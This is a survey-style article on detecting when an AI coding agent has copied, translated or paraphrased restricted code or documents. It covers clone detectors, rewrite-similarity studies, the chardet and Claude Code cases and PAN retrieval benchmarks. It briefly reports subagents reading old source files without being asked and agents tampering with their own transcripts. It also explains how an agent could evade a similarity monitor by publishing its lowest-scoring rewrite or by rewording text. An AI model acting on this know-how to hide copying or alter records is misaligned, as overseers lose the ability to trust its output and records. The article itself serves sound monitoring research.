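Researchers disagreed about how much harder the task becomes when the languages differ. *Investigating the Efficacy of Large Language Models for Code Clone Detection* (2024) found that ChatGPT did almost as well on Java–Ruby pairs as on Java–Java pairs, while older trained detectors did worse on the mixed pairs. But *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that Moumoula and colleagues found in 2025 that even advanced language models struggled to recognise equivalent programs across languages, and that dedicated embedding models did better.

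Some of the disagreement may come from the test data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) tested five language models on seven datasets. The models did noticeably better on programs from CodeNet, a collection of contest solutions, than on BigCloneBench, the open-source Java collection that Zhang and Saber used for their human-written clones.

More recently, Sun and colleagues tested nine models on 500 contest problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini performed best overall. When the two programs in a pair were written in different languages, it correctly identified 81 to 85% of equivalent pairs and 87 to 93% of non-equivalent ones. Its results were similar when both programs were in the same language.

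Several small models gave the same answer nearly every time. Mistral-7B, for example, labelled all the equivalent cross-language pairs as equivalent, but also 98 to 99% of the non-equivalent ones.

o4-mini was less accurate on hard problems than its average suggests. In same-language pairs, it answered yes for 83% of equivalent programs on the easiest problems but only 54% on the hardest. For non-equivalent programs, yes answers rose from 5.5% to 33%. The model was also more likely to answer yes when two programs had similar structure, even after the researchers accounted for whether they were equivalent. A rewrite that changes the structure may therefore mislead a language model as well as a token matcher.

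Sun and colleagues asked o4-mini about each of 900 pairs three times, and its answers were inconsistent on 162 of them. They then gave 81 pairs that it had got wrong at least twice to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models failed on 24, though some of these may have been among the mislabelled pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 alone gave the expected answer on 17 and Gemini 3 Flash alone on 12, so asking several models could catch some errors. The researchers did not run either newer model on the full test, and the percentages for o4-mini probably understate what a newer model could do.

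### What the benchmarks count as a match

Two other studies from 2026 report higher or steadier scores, but they used easier comparisons. Both give an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If half the pairs in a test match, a detector that labels every pair a match has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Scores therefore need to be well above 0.67 to mean much.

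Khajezade and colleagues wanted a small model that a company could run on its own computers without sending code to an outside provider. They used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek-R1 compared thousands of program pairs from CodeNet and explained its decisions. The researchers kept 10,671 explanations that led to the right answer and trained two small models on them.

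The better of the two, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, originally gave a usable answer for only 24 to 51% of pairs, depending on the test. The researchers then added a second prompt and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "yes" or "no" as the next word. With both changes, it answered every time and had an F1 of 0.74 to 0.76 for all four language pairs.

The model did only slightly better than it would have by always answering yes. On Python–Java pairs from problems not in the training data, it had a recall of 87% and a precision of 65.6%. Given 500 matching pairs and 500 non-matching ones, it found 435 of the matches but also wrongly flagged about 228 pairs of programs that solved different problems.

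In *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging*, Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a trained pair classifier, a model that processes two programs together and predicts whether they match. They started with UniXcoder, whose original training included syntax trees, and trained it further on Java and Python contest solutions from the CLCDSA dataset. It reached an F1 of 0.924 on Java–Python pairs. A second copy of UniXcoder, trained on Java–Java clones, reached 0.940 on Java–Java pairs but only 0.269 on the Java–Python pairs.

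Roy and colleagues then combined the two specialists without further training. They subtracted the original model's numerical weights from each specialist's to find what training had changed. They discarded the smallest changes, resolved conflicts where one specialist had increased a weight and the other had reduced it, and added the remaining changes to the original model. The merged model scored 0.839 on Java–Python pairs and 0.890 on Java–Java pairs. Two companies could use this method to combine detectors without showing each other their code.

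The merged model did badly on Java clones written by an AI model, which neither specialist had seen in training. Its F1 was 0.450, and the best F1 from any merged model was 0.609. Half the pairs in this test matched, so always answering yes would have scored higher than both. The merged UniXcoder's precision was 0.516, so its flags were hardly more reliable than random guesses. These results matter for monitoring AI agents because a monitor would mostly deal with AI-written code.

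| Study | Programs and languages | Pairs that should not match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khajezade and colleagues | CodeNet: Python–Java, Rust–Java, Rust–Python, Rust–Ruby | Solutions to different problems | F1 of 0.74–0.76 |
| Roy and colleagues | CLCDSA: Java–Python | Solutions to different problems | F1 of 0.924 for the specialist, 0.839 for the merged model |
| Sun and colleagues | PolyHuman: C++–Java, Java–Python, Python–C++ | A correct and a failed solution to the same problem | 81–85% of equivalent and 87–93% of non-equivalent pairs judged correctly |

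A detector can do well in the first two tests by recognising the task each program performs. It can tell a program that sorts a list from one that finds a route through a maze without examining either closely. Sun and colleagues set a harder test, because both programs in a non-equivalent pair attempt the same problem and may differ in only one detail. But their labels don't suit a search for copies either, since a translation with one mistake would count as non-equivalent.

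A bigger problem is that the matching pairs in all three datasets are separate solutions to the same contest task, and neither program need be a translation of the other. A detector with a perfect score would therefore flag programs that two people had written independently. To measure how well a detector finds copies, researchers would need to compare its results on translated programs with its results on independent solutions to the same task in the same target language. None of the three studies did this.

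### Searching a large protected codebase

In these tests, someone had already chosen which two programs to compare. The payments company would have to search all its private code for the source of each public function. Suppose it has 50,000 private functions and is about to release 200 public ones, which makes 10 million pairs. Roy and colleagues found that a small language model took 0.189 seconds to judge each pair on one graphics processor. At that rate, checking the release would take almost 22 days. Their trained classifiers take a few milliseconds per pair, so the check would take hours, but the number of pairs still grows with every private function the company adds.

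Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection*, compute one embedding for each function and store it. A nearest-neighbour search then finds the closest embeddings without comparing every pair. The payments company would need to process its 50,000 private functions only once and could add new ones as programmers wrote them.

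The results still need checking. When Chochlov and colleagues tested models on a large commercial codebase, the best single model had a precision of 39.7% and the best combination of two models reached 46.9%, so more than half of the suggested clones were wrong in both cases. The test did not focus on translated code.

A company could use embeddings to make a shortlist, then check it with the same small language model, which is slower. If it kept the 20 closest private functions for each public one, it would have 4,000 pairs to check, which the model could finish in about 13 minutes. But this would miss the true source of a function if it were not among those 20, which could easily happen if the agent had spread one private function across several public ones.

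### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its AI programming tool, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The company had released a software update containing a file that let anyone recover the original code. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*, Anthropic called it a packaging mistake caused by human error and said there had been no security breach.

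Copies spread on GitHub within hours. A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, soon published a Python version called Claw-Code. According to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, Jin rewrote the core architecture with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The project later changed languages, and a copy of the repository, UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, is 96% Rust. The case shows that one person with AI tools can quickly reproduce a large program's design in another language, though Jin directed the original rewrite and no AI agent decided to copy the code.

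Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the leaked code under US copyright law. The request took down about 8,100 repositories, including legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had published on purpose. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, called the breadth of the request unintentional, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic retracts mass GitHub takedown after accidentally leaking Claude Code source code* (Drecksler, 2026). Anthropic then limited the request to one repository and 96 forks, which are copies that GitHub records as descending from another repository. GitHub has no such record for rewritten code unless its author links it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, a programmer's AI-assisted rewrites kept the code available despite the takedowns.

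Claw-Code's makers say that it contains no proprietary Anthropic files and was developed independently. Any complete translation could also contain no proprietary files, so their absence does little to show independent development. IBTimes UK describes Claw-Code as a clean-room rewrite, but also says that Jin ported the leaked code. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, the people who write the new program never see the original and work only from a description of what it does, whereas porting normally means working from the original code. Comparing the two programs could show how much of the design they share, but not whether the people and AI tools that wrote the new code had seen the old.

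Anthropic may not be able to rely on copyright law either. heise online cites reports that Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and US courts have refused copyright protection for works that AI creates without human authorship. A company's rules for its own agents can be stricter than copyright law. If the payments company forbids its agent to pass on the design of its retry system, a Python version that reproduces the design breaks that rule even if it contains none of the original Java.

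## Telling a rewritten repository from independent work

On 2 March 2026, Dan Blanchard released version 7.0 of chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. He had maintained the library for more than a decade, and he rewrote it from the ground up with Anthropic's Claude. Earlier versions carried the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets anyone change and redistribute the code as long as changed versions keep the same terms. Blanchard released the rewrite under the MIT licence, which has no such condition.

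Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original in 2006, objected two days later. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because they knew the old code so well. Blanchard agreed that he knew it well, but said that when he compared version 7.0 with its predecessor in JPlag, the highest similarity score was 1.29%, whereas other releases had scores of roughly 80 to 93%. He also said that he had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source, and had told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code.

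Pilgrim's argument concerns how the code was produced, while Blanchard's concerns what the result looks like. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that derived code may not resemble the original. A translation of chardet into Lisp would score very low on similarity, yet most people would say it derived from the original. In a comment that Willison reproduces, Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for concluding that chardet 7.0 had to carry the LGPL. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable expression from earlier versions in the new one. By June 2026 the dispute had not reached the courts, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), and the legal question was still open.

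Chardet was public code and Blanchard announced the rewrite, so this was not disguised copying. But if the payments company's agent published a whole library that looked new, the company would face the same technical question of whether the code was a rewrite or independent work.

The 1.29% is JPlag's maximum score, which divides by the length of the shorter program, so the difference in size between the two versions does not explain why the score is so low. Version 6.0 had about 293,000 lines, most of them generated tables, and version 7.0 has about 4,000. A formula that counts the length of both programs would give less than 3% (roughly 8,000/297,000) even if all 4,000 lines had come from the old version. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, lists the three matches behind a later figure of 1.30%. They total 47 tokens and consist of some import statements, the set-up of a command-line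 tool, and a list of short values.

### Rewriting with the original at hand

A very low similarity score would be good evidence of independence if rewrites made from the original always scored well above unrelated code. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested whether source-conditioned rewrites, which are made with the original available to the writer, always score that high.

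The researchers took six popular copyleft Python projects, each under 15,000 lines of code, including a face-swapping program, a speech generator and a tool that sets up a private network. An agent worked in a folder containing the original. The human operator pasted in fixed prompts and told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early, but never edited the code.

Each project had a fixed behavioural test of five or six cases. Each case ran the original and the rewrite on the same input and compared the images, video, text or other files they produced. A rewrite passed if its output was close enough to the original's in every case, and the agent could keep repairing it until it passed.

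Five models produced the first 15 rewrites, all of the face-swapping program, using three different prompts. All 15 eventually passed. The median rewriting session took 18 minutes and the median repair session 15. When the agent was asked to keep the file layout, the median JPlag score was 64%, so JPlag still caught most of the copying. When it was asked for a new architecture, the median fell to 22%.

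The Luxembourg researchers used the new-architecture prompt for the other 54 rewrites, in which three models each rewrote the six projects three times. Of these, 42 scored below 25%, including six below 5%, and 34 of the 42 also passed the behavioural test.

Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other. Twenty-two of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own original, so their JPlag scores did not distinguish them from unrelated code. The lowest of these scores was 1.8%, slightly above chardet 7.0's 1.29%. But unrelated programs often score in this range too, and the researchers consider 1.29% compatible with both an independent program and a rewrite of the original.

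### The same request, three times

The scores also varied widely across identical requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the network tool three times, and the results scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. A reviewer with a 25% threshold would have flagged two rewrites and cleared the other.

The Luxembourg study measures how much of the variation in scores occurs between identical requests. For each combination of project and model, this variation is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their mean. The three scores above have a mean of 29.7%, so their distances from it are 18.5, 27.5 and 9 points, and the squares add up to about 1,180. The sums for all 18 combinations together made up 61% of the total variation among the 54 scores. Differences between projects accounted for 14%, and differences between models for only 0.1%. The remaining 25% came from particular models doing unusually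 well or badly on particular projects.

In 7 of the 18 combinations, the three runs fell on both sides of the 25% threshold. Choosing another threshold would not have solved the problem, since the runs still split in 12 combinations at 15% and in 5 at 30%.

This is partly because an agent chooses a different architecture each time. Agents also sometimes left files from the original in place or restructured the code again during repair. One rewrite of Heretic, a tool that removes refusals from language models, went from 11.2% to 80.4% during repair. With Heretic excluded, repetition still accounted for 52% of the variation.

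A monitor with access only to the published version sees one result from this wide range, and an agent could have produced several versions and published the one with the lowest score. Comparing several suspected copies with one another would not help much either, because two rewrites of the same project had a median similarity of 8%, compared with 3% for rewrites of different projects.

### Why the comparison group matters

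Since token similarity revealed so little, the researchers looked for traces that might survive a change of architecture. For each original, they recorded the outside libraries it imports and distinctive details such as unusual strings and numbers, configuration settings and the names of library functions it calls. They then counted how many of these reappeared in the rewrites.

This seemed to work well at first. Rewrites kept 54% of the original's imports, compared with 10% in unrelated projects, and 48% of its distinctive facts, compared with 13%. Among the 42 rewrites that scored below 25% with JPlag, 93% shared more distinctive facts with their original than any unrelated project did.

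The result changed when the researchers added same-task controls. One team member wrote a new version of each project from a description of what it should do, without copying from the original. On average, these controls contained 54% of the original's imports, the same share as the rewrites, and slightly more of its distinctive facts than the rewrites did. The table uses more facts than the comparison with unrelated projects did.

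| Project | Original's facts found in the control | Average for the nine rewrites | Rewrites above the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 44.0% | 41.5% | 4 |
| algo (private networks) | 17.8% | 49.3% | 9 |
| AgenticSeek (AI agent) | 71.1% | 42.4% | 0 |
| ChatTTS (speech) | 42.9% | 49.0% | 5 |
| PDFMathTranslate (translation) | 48.0% | 31.5% | 0 |
| Heretic (removing refusals) | 74.1% | 53.2% | 1 |

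As a way of telling rewrites from controls, shared imports had an AUROC of 0.45 and distinctive facts 0.40. Neither did better than guessing.

The researchers selected facts that were rare among six projects from different fields. Many such facts are rare only because the other five projects do something else. For example, a face-swapping program needs much the same image libraries whoever writes it. A signal that separates copies from unrelated code may therefore be detecting a shared task rather than copying.

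For the payments company, finding a certain bank error code in a public retry function is weak evidence of copying if most independently written retry functions for that bank would mention it too. Suppose 90% of copied functions would mention the code, and 85% of independent ones. The code is then only 1.06 times as common in copies, so finding it would raise the probability of copying from 50% to just 51%. If copies were instead compared with unrelated functions, of which 5% would mention the code, it would be 18 times as common in copies, and the probability would rise to 95%. The 47-minute limit is much better evidence because another programmer would be unlikely to choose it.

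Blanchard makes an informal comparison of this kind. He says encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM use many of the same basic techniques as chardet 7.0, such as ruling out encodings in which the bytes would be invalid. He also found that the new chardet shares a table of equivalent encodings with the old one, but argues that any encoding detector would need the facts in it. Checking whether the other detectors contain the same table would test that argument.

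### How much six controls can show

The controls are the weakest part of the Luxembourg study, as its authors acknowledge. Each project has only one, and the same person wrote all six after reading the originals. That person also wrote the specifications and the behavioural tests. The first controls were much smaller than the rewrites, so their author extended them after the team had seen its first results. This reversed the result for the face-swapping program, where the average rewrite went from containing 8.3 points more of the original's facts than the control to containing 2.5 points fewer.

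Each control also had to score 0% against its original with JPlag, which may have pushed the author away from natural choices. Because of this requirement, the controls also can't show how high an honest solution to the same task would normally score. The control for algo left out the part that sets up remote servers, which lowered its share of the original's facts. The rewrites still scored clearly higher when the researchers compared only the module that both versions covered.

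The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only six innocent examples. The 95% intervals run from 0.28 to 0.65 for imports and from 0.15 to 0.67 for distinctive facts. The researchers found no separation, but they don't claim that none exists.

The behavioural tests ran only 20 to 58% of the lines in the originals, so a rewrite could pass them and still behave differently in the code they didn't run. Five of the six projects are applications built on machine-learning libraries, and much of their code calls functions that other people wrote. Projects built around their own algorithms, such as chardet, might leave more recognisable traces when rewritten.

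*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses many more controls. It started from 282 real repositories and compared agents' rewrites with independent projects in the same field. To produce each rewrite, an agent described what a repository does, then rebuilt it from the description with the source hidden. Hu and colleagues kept only the rewrites that passed their behavioural checks.

The best detector that could process the whole benchmark was UniXcoder, a general-purpose embedding model for code. Its AUROC for telling related repositories from independent ones was 0.66. In a separate test with 20 candidate sources for each rewrite, it ranked the true source first 22% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

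Hu and colleagues then asked whether the match was close enough to count as evidence. They set a separate threshold for each source:

threshold = highest similarity between the source and any independent project in its comparison group

A detector succeeds only if it ranks the source first among the 20 candidates and scores the rewrite as more similar to the source than any independent project is. If three independent projects have similarities of 0.71, 0.78 and 0.83 to the source, the rewrite has to score above 0.83. At 0.80, the source might still rank first, but an independent project would resemble it more than the rewrite does. UniXcoder met both conditions for only 1% of rewrites, and no other detector met them for more than 2%.

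Translation explains only part of the difficulty. When both versions were in Java, UniXcoder's AUROC rose to 0.83, but only 9% of related pairs exceeded the threshold. Another embedding model, GraphCodeBERT, flagged 50% of related Java pairs but also 24% of the independent ones.

Always naming the closest candidate would also be risky, because the real source may not be in the library. When the researchers removed the real source from the library in 20 of the tests, the embedding model CodeBERT wrongly identified another project as the source five times. They tested existing detectors and general-purpose embedding models, so a detector built for this task might do better.

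### Clean rooms and session records

Software companies have used an older method, the clean-room rewrite, to show that a program is independent. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and another team writes the new code using only that specification. The company can then point to records showing that the two teams were kept separate. Willison gives the example of Compaq, which used this method in 1982 to reproduce the built-in software of IBM's personal computer.

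In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a US appeals court ruled that a rewrite made this way did not infringe copyright. Before comparing the two programs, the court set aside elements dictated by efficiency or outside requirements. Same-task controls serve a similar purpose by showing which features the task would produce anyway.

Chardet 7.0 did not have this separation, as Blanchard said from the start. Meeker notes in *The Chardet Controversy* that no open-source project can completely insulate a developer from code that is already public. A coding agent makes separation even harder because the same agent can read the original and write the replacement.

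Even a strict clean room may not protect restricted material. It is meant to keep copyrightable expression out of the new program, but its specification deliberately describes what the old program does. Hu and colleagues tested 29 repositories and found that an agent could rebuild 24 of them from detailed descriptions of behaviour, with each rebuild passing every check. Descriptions of purpose alone produced no rebuild that met the required standard. To keep its retry rules private, the payments company has to treat a detailed specification of them as restricted material too.

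The Luxembourg researchers conclude that evidence of how a repository was produced is more useful than evidence from the repository itself. In their study, the session record revealed that the agent had the original, because the record contained the prompts, logs and workspace contents. Similarity scores and shared facts did not reveal this.

In the chardet case, Blanchard later reviewed and published the transcripts of his sessions, and they qualify his statement that the rewrite had no access to the old source. He had directed Claude to some old files, which he says were mostly or entirely his own work. On 27 February, subagents (helper agents that Claude starts for parts of a task) also read a 567-line file from version 6.0, without his asking, to check how some old settings behaved.

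Blanchard says the new detection engine was already complete two days earlier and that Claude never opened the old files containing the core detection code. He considers the new version independent but admits he should have set stricter limits on the subagents. JPlag's score was practically the same in his first and later accounts, and only the transcripts showed that the agents had read old code.

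The transcripts also recorded failed attempts. On the first day, a subagent tried to list the files in Blanchard's copy of the old repository, and he refused. A monitor could treat such a request as an early warning, although in this case the agent may have been looking only for background information. The July incident showed that agents may tamper with their own transcripts, so the company would need to keep its record where the agent cannot change it.

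### What a model may already know

Even if an agent started in an empty workspace, without a copy of the original, the model may have seen the code in its training data. Blanchard tested this by asking Claude to describe the old chardet from memory, without searching the web. Claude reproduced much of the design, including how the library uses tables to check sequences of bytes. It also made mistakes, such as a wrong formula for one confidence score and invented names for states that have none in the code.

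Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured a related effect called functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces what a function from its training data does, but in different wording. They gave each of four open models the first line of a function, which states its name and inputs, and up to 250 tokens of the surrounding code. Each model wrote the rest of the function, and a coding agent then ran the original and the new version on the same inputs.

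Like the studies of rewritten repositories, the experiment needed a control. The researchers used an earlier or less specialised version of each model, from before it was trained on the data in question. They counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- The trained model's version gave the same results as the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- The wording of the two versions differed enough to score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences.
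- The control model's version agreed with the original on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The trained model wrote a function with a different structure that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, although its BLEU score was only 0.26. The control model's version never gave the right result.

Between 0.3 and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and programming language. The researchers selected functions with meaningful logic, such as business rules, that an owner might want to protect. For the largest model, comparing the text would have missed 92% of the functions flagged by running the code. In a test on Python functions, the best language model judge found 68% of the functional matches with a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 26 to 29% for text measures.

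Meeus and colleagues note that the control models are imperfect because the later training also included other code, so some of the apparent memorisation may reflect a general improvement in programming. Functions that the largest model reproduced in different wording tended to have many variants with similar meaning in the training data. For Python, they averaged 83 variants, compared with 14 for other functions. A unique private function may therefore be less likely to be reproduced this way than a common one.

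If the payments company had trained a model on its private repository, an agent using that model might reproduce the retry rules without opening any private files, so its session record would show no access to those files. To check for this, the company could give the same task to the version of the model from before that training. If only the trained version repeatedly chose a limit of 47 minutes, the private code would be the likely source.

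## Tracing paraphrased text to its source

The payments company's agent can read documents as well as code. Suppose an internal design note explains the 47-minute limit:

> The bank deletes each idempotency key after 48 minutes, so retry delays must not exceed 47 minutes.

An idempotency key is a code that lets a bank recognise a repeated request and avoid charging the customer twice. A week later, the agent publishes a guide for customers that includes this sentence:

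> Never leave more than 47 minutes between attempts, or the processor will have forgotten the idempotency key.

A monitor with a copy of every company document can look for the guide's source in two stages, which *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe et al., 2026) calls source retrieval and text alignment. Retrieval searches the whole collection and ranks the documents that the guide might draw on. Alignment then matches passages in the guide with passages in the top-ranked documents. It can use slow comparisons because it handles only a few documents, but it can't recover a source that retrieval missed.

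Much of the public evidence on both stages comes from PAN, a workshop series that has run text forensics competitions since 2007.

### What survives in one sentence

The two sentences about the 47-minute limit share no more than two words in a row ("47 minutes" and "idempotency key"), so a tool that looks for longer matches finds nothing.

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, ignores word order. It scores each document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Each shared word adds:

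ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) × f(k + 1)/(f + k(1 − b + bL))

N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The word occurs f times in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average document length. Typical settings for the constants are k = 1.5 and b = 0.75.

Suppose the company has 100,000 documents, of which 20,000 contain "minutes" and 40 contain "idempotency". The first factor is 1.6 for "minutes" and 7.8 for "idempotency", so the rare word counts almost five times as much. The second factor limits the effect of repetition, so in a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count only about twice as much as one.

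Embedding search works for text as it does for code. It can match "deletes" with "forgotten" and "bank" with "processor", which BM25 treats as unrelated. But it also finds other advice about retry timing, including from companies that have never seen the design note. Changing 47 to 30 may also barely change the embedding.

Many systems combine the two. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each document's position in the two rankings:

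score = 1/(60 + BM25 rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

If the design note ranks 4th with BM25 and 6th with embeddings, it scores 1/64 + 1/66, or about 0.031. A public article on idempotency keys that ranks 1st with BM25 but 300th with embeddings scores about 0.019. The design note therefore ranks higher in the combined list, although it was first in neither ranking.

A reranker then takes the best candidates and processes each one together with the query, like the trained pair classifiers for code.

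| Method | What it can match in the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of three or more words | Nothing | Light rewording breaks every run |
| BM25 | "idempotency", "key", "47", "minutes" | Other documents use the same terms |
| Embeddings | The advice to keep retries close together, and the reason | Independent advice has the same meaning |
| BM25 and embeddings combined | The rare terms and the meaning | Documents on the same topic score well on both |
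| Reranker | The link between the limit and the lost key | The source may be missing from the shortlist |

The collection can contain text other than confidential documents. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), for example, applies retrieval to a provider's log of its own models' outputs.

### Aligning passages in PAN 2025

Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, tested alignment separately from retrieval. They assembled 78,038 pairs of scientific papers on similar subjects. In 54,173 pairs, they replaced some paragraphs of the second paper with a language model's paraphrases of paragraphs from the first. In another 18,939, a model paraphrased parts of the second paper without using the first. They used these pairs to test whether a system detects copying or only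 a language model's style.

The simplest embedding method matched each paragraph of the second paper to the closest paragraph in the first and flagged the pair if their similarity passed a threshold. With Linq, an embedding model designed for retrieval, this method recovered an average of 83% of each copied passage (macro recall of 0.83), but an average of only 45% of the text in each flagged passage was copied (macro precision of 0.45). These averages give short and long passages the same weight. A word-overlap program from PAN's 2012 competition had a recall of only 0.05.

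Some embedding methods did worse than this. One based on Llama flagged innocent paraphrases about twice as often as copied paragraphs. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suspect this happened because the two papers in each pair were so close in subject that even their original paragraphs had similar meanings. The payments company would have the same problem, since its public guides and internal notes describe the same product.

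The methods also transferred badly to PAN's older dataset from 2012. The table gives macro recall and precision on both.

| Method | 2025 recall | 2025 precision | 2012 recall | 2012 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings, by paragraph | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Foshan University, embeddings by sentence | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Team jrluo, word filter and trained classifier | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
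| Word-overlap program from 2012 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.93 |

The length of the copied passages is part of the explanation. The 2025 data contains whole copied paragraphs, whereas earlier PAN datasets often contain a single copied sentence or less, embedded in other text. Comparing paragraph with paragraph therefore suits only the newer data. Linq also reported each copied passage in the older dataset about eight times, in overlapping or separate fragments.

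Foshan University's system already worked with sentences, so its losses on the older texts have a different cause. Its designers chose the similarity threshold using the 2025 training data, and that threshold probably didn't suit the older texts. The word-overlap program instead did worse on the 2025 texts, because the older copies kept more of their wording.

### Searching 100,000 papers in PAN 2026

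Bevendorff and colleagues considered the 2025 task unrealistic because few plagiarists start with a genuine paper and replace some of its paragraphs. They also argued that exact passage boundaries mean less once a model has thoroughly reworded the text. PAN therefore returned to retrieval for 2026.

In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had four language models write new articles, each based on two to four related papers. Competing systems had to find those sources among 100,000 papers. The main test used 200 of the articles.

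The best team, JLP, found 85% of the sources in its top 10 results and 96% in its top 100. It used every sentence of an article as a separate query, searched with both BM25 and embeddings, and combined the rankings. Single sentences worked better than all the longer passages the team tried. An article may blend four papers, but many of its sentences probably draw on only one.

JLP had also made 200 practice articles from the same collection and used them to tune its settings. A company could do the same with its own documents if it kept the practice material as secure as the originals.

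BM25 alone ranked 58% of the sources in its top 10 results, compared with 45% for Linq, the strongest method of the previous year. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to technical vocabulary. Physics and computer science use many exact terms that have no good synonym, so a paraphrase tends to keep them, and a long article contains many. About two thirds of the test articles drew on physics papers. A memo about staffing or a negotiation would contain fewer such terms for BM25 to match.

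*Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) found that court cases, too, often remained linkable to their originals after ordinary rewriting, because unusual word sequences survived. The same work largely succeeds in removing those sequences, so a monitor can't count on them if the writer knows they help trace the text.

Matching numbers did poorly, placing only 17% of sources in the top 10. The organisers had expected it to work because language models tend to preserve numbers as facts. A likely problem is that figures such as 10 or 0.5 occur in thousands of papers, while an article that condenses several sources omits most of their unusual figures. In the payments example, "47" is useful mainly in combination with "idempotency".

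Reranking could lower retrieval accuracy. Team ENGsTF found 65% of sources in the top 10 by combining BM25 with an embedding model. Reordering the candidates with a reranker reduced this to 57%, while blending the reranker's scores with the original ones raised it to 67%. The reranker could only process articles in pieces, and the team kept the highest score from any piece, so one passage on a shared topic could raise the wrong paper's rank.

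### How the test articles were chosen

The main test favours retrieval, because the organisers selected articles that still contained traces of their sources. They began with 898 usable articles and discarded about 30% because of their length. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the rest on criteria such as the number of searchable clues and whether at least two sources were visible. GPT-5.4 used these scores to pick 50 articles from each writing model. It could also reject articles whose sources were too obvious, but the selection still removed many of the hardest cases, which matter most for AI control.

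At least one system traced 199 of the 200 articles. The remaining article discussed digital tools for mental well-being, although its sources were about video production and computer vision, so the model had apparently not used them.

A second set of 543 articles had no such selection. One model, GPT-OSS, wrote each article from three whole papers. The organisers later found invalid articles in this set, and the results below come from their corrected version.

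| Method | Main set, top 10 | Main set, top 100 | Second set, top 10 | Second set, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP | 85.4% | 96.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ENGsTF, BM25 and E5 embeddings | 61.2% | 82.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% |
| BM25 | 57.7% | 78.2% | 55.0% | 73.4% |
| Linq embeddings | 44.5% | 72.6% | 53.3% | 78.9% |
| Matching numbers | 17.0% | 22.0% | 8.7% | 15.9% |

Surprisingly, several methods found more sources in the second set, but they were less reliable at putting any true source near the top. Mean reciprocal rank measures this by giving each article a score of 1 if its highest-ranked true source comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, then averaging the scores. It fell from 0.83 to 0.57 for BM25 and from 0.88 to 0.77 for ENGsTF's combined search.

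The second set seems to mix very easy articles with very hard ones. In the main set, the models merged papers one after another, so later steps could remove traces of the first sources, whereas in the second set GPT-OSS had all three papers at once. Because of this difference, comparing the sets doesn't show how much the selection alone raised the scores.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues question whether an article with no traceable source material is plagiarism. A monitor can't determine this from the article, because it would contain no traceable material whether the model didn't use its sources or disguised them perfectly.

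Bevendorff and colleagues had planned to include authentic documents, for which a system should report that the collection holds no source. The published scores cover only plagiarised articles and measure only how high the sources rank, so there is no false-positive rate, which a company would need before letting such a system block anything.

### Copied ideas

The agent could also have written, "Keep the gap between tries to about three quarters of an hour." This passes on nearly all of the restricted knowledge without using any rare words from the design note. When an agent reuses ideas without the wording, there is no matching text to find, so the reuse may be visible only to someone who understands both documents.

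*More of the same?* (2026), an analysis of originality in scientific papers, separates the two by having a model condense each of two matched passages into a statement of at most 20 words, without seeing the other passage. Comparing the statements shows whether the passages make the same point. The approach suits broad scientific ideas better than a detail such as the 47-minute limit, which a short summary could easily omit.

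In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) studied the reuse of ideas in 50 research documents written by AI. They used an existing system to generate 36 proposals on 12 topics. The other 14 documents were showcase examples that developers of such systems had published, including ten papers by The AI Scientist, a program that automates research and writes up the results.

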